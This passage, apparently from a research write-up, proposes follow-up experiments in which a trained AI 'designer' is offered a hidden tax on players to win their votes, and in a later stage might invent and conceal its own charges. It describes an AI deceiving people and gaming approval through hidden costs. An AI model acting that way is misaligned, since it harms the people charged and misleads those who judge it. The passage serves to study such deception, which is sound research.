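A second stage could set the hidden tax at 22, 25 or 30 points instead of 20, to measure how much extra cost the designer would impose on players to win their votes. A language model could also write the descriptions in some groups, which would separate the effect of the tax's design from that of its description.

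This experiment offers the designer a hidden tax and tests only whether training makes it choose that tax more often. If it does, the researchers could next let the designer invent its own charges and see whether it hides them in ways nobody had suggested.
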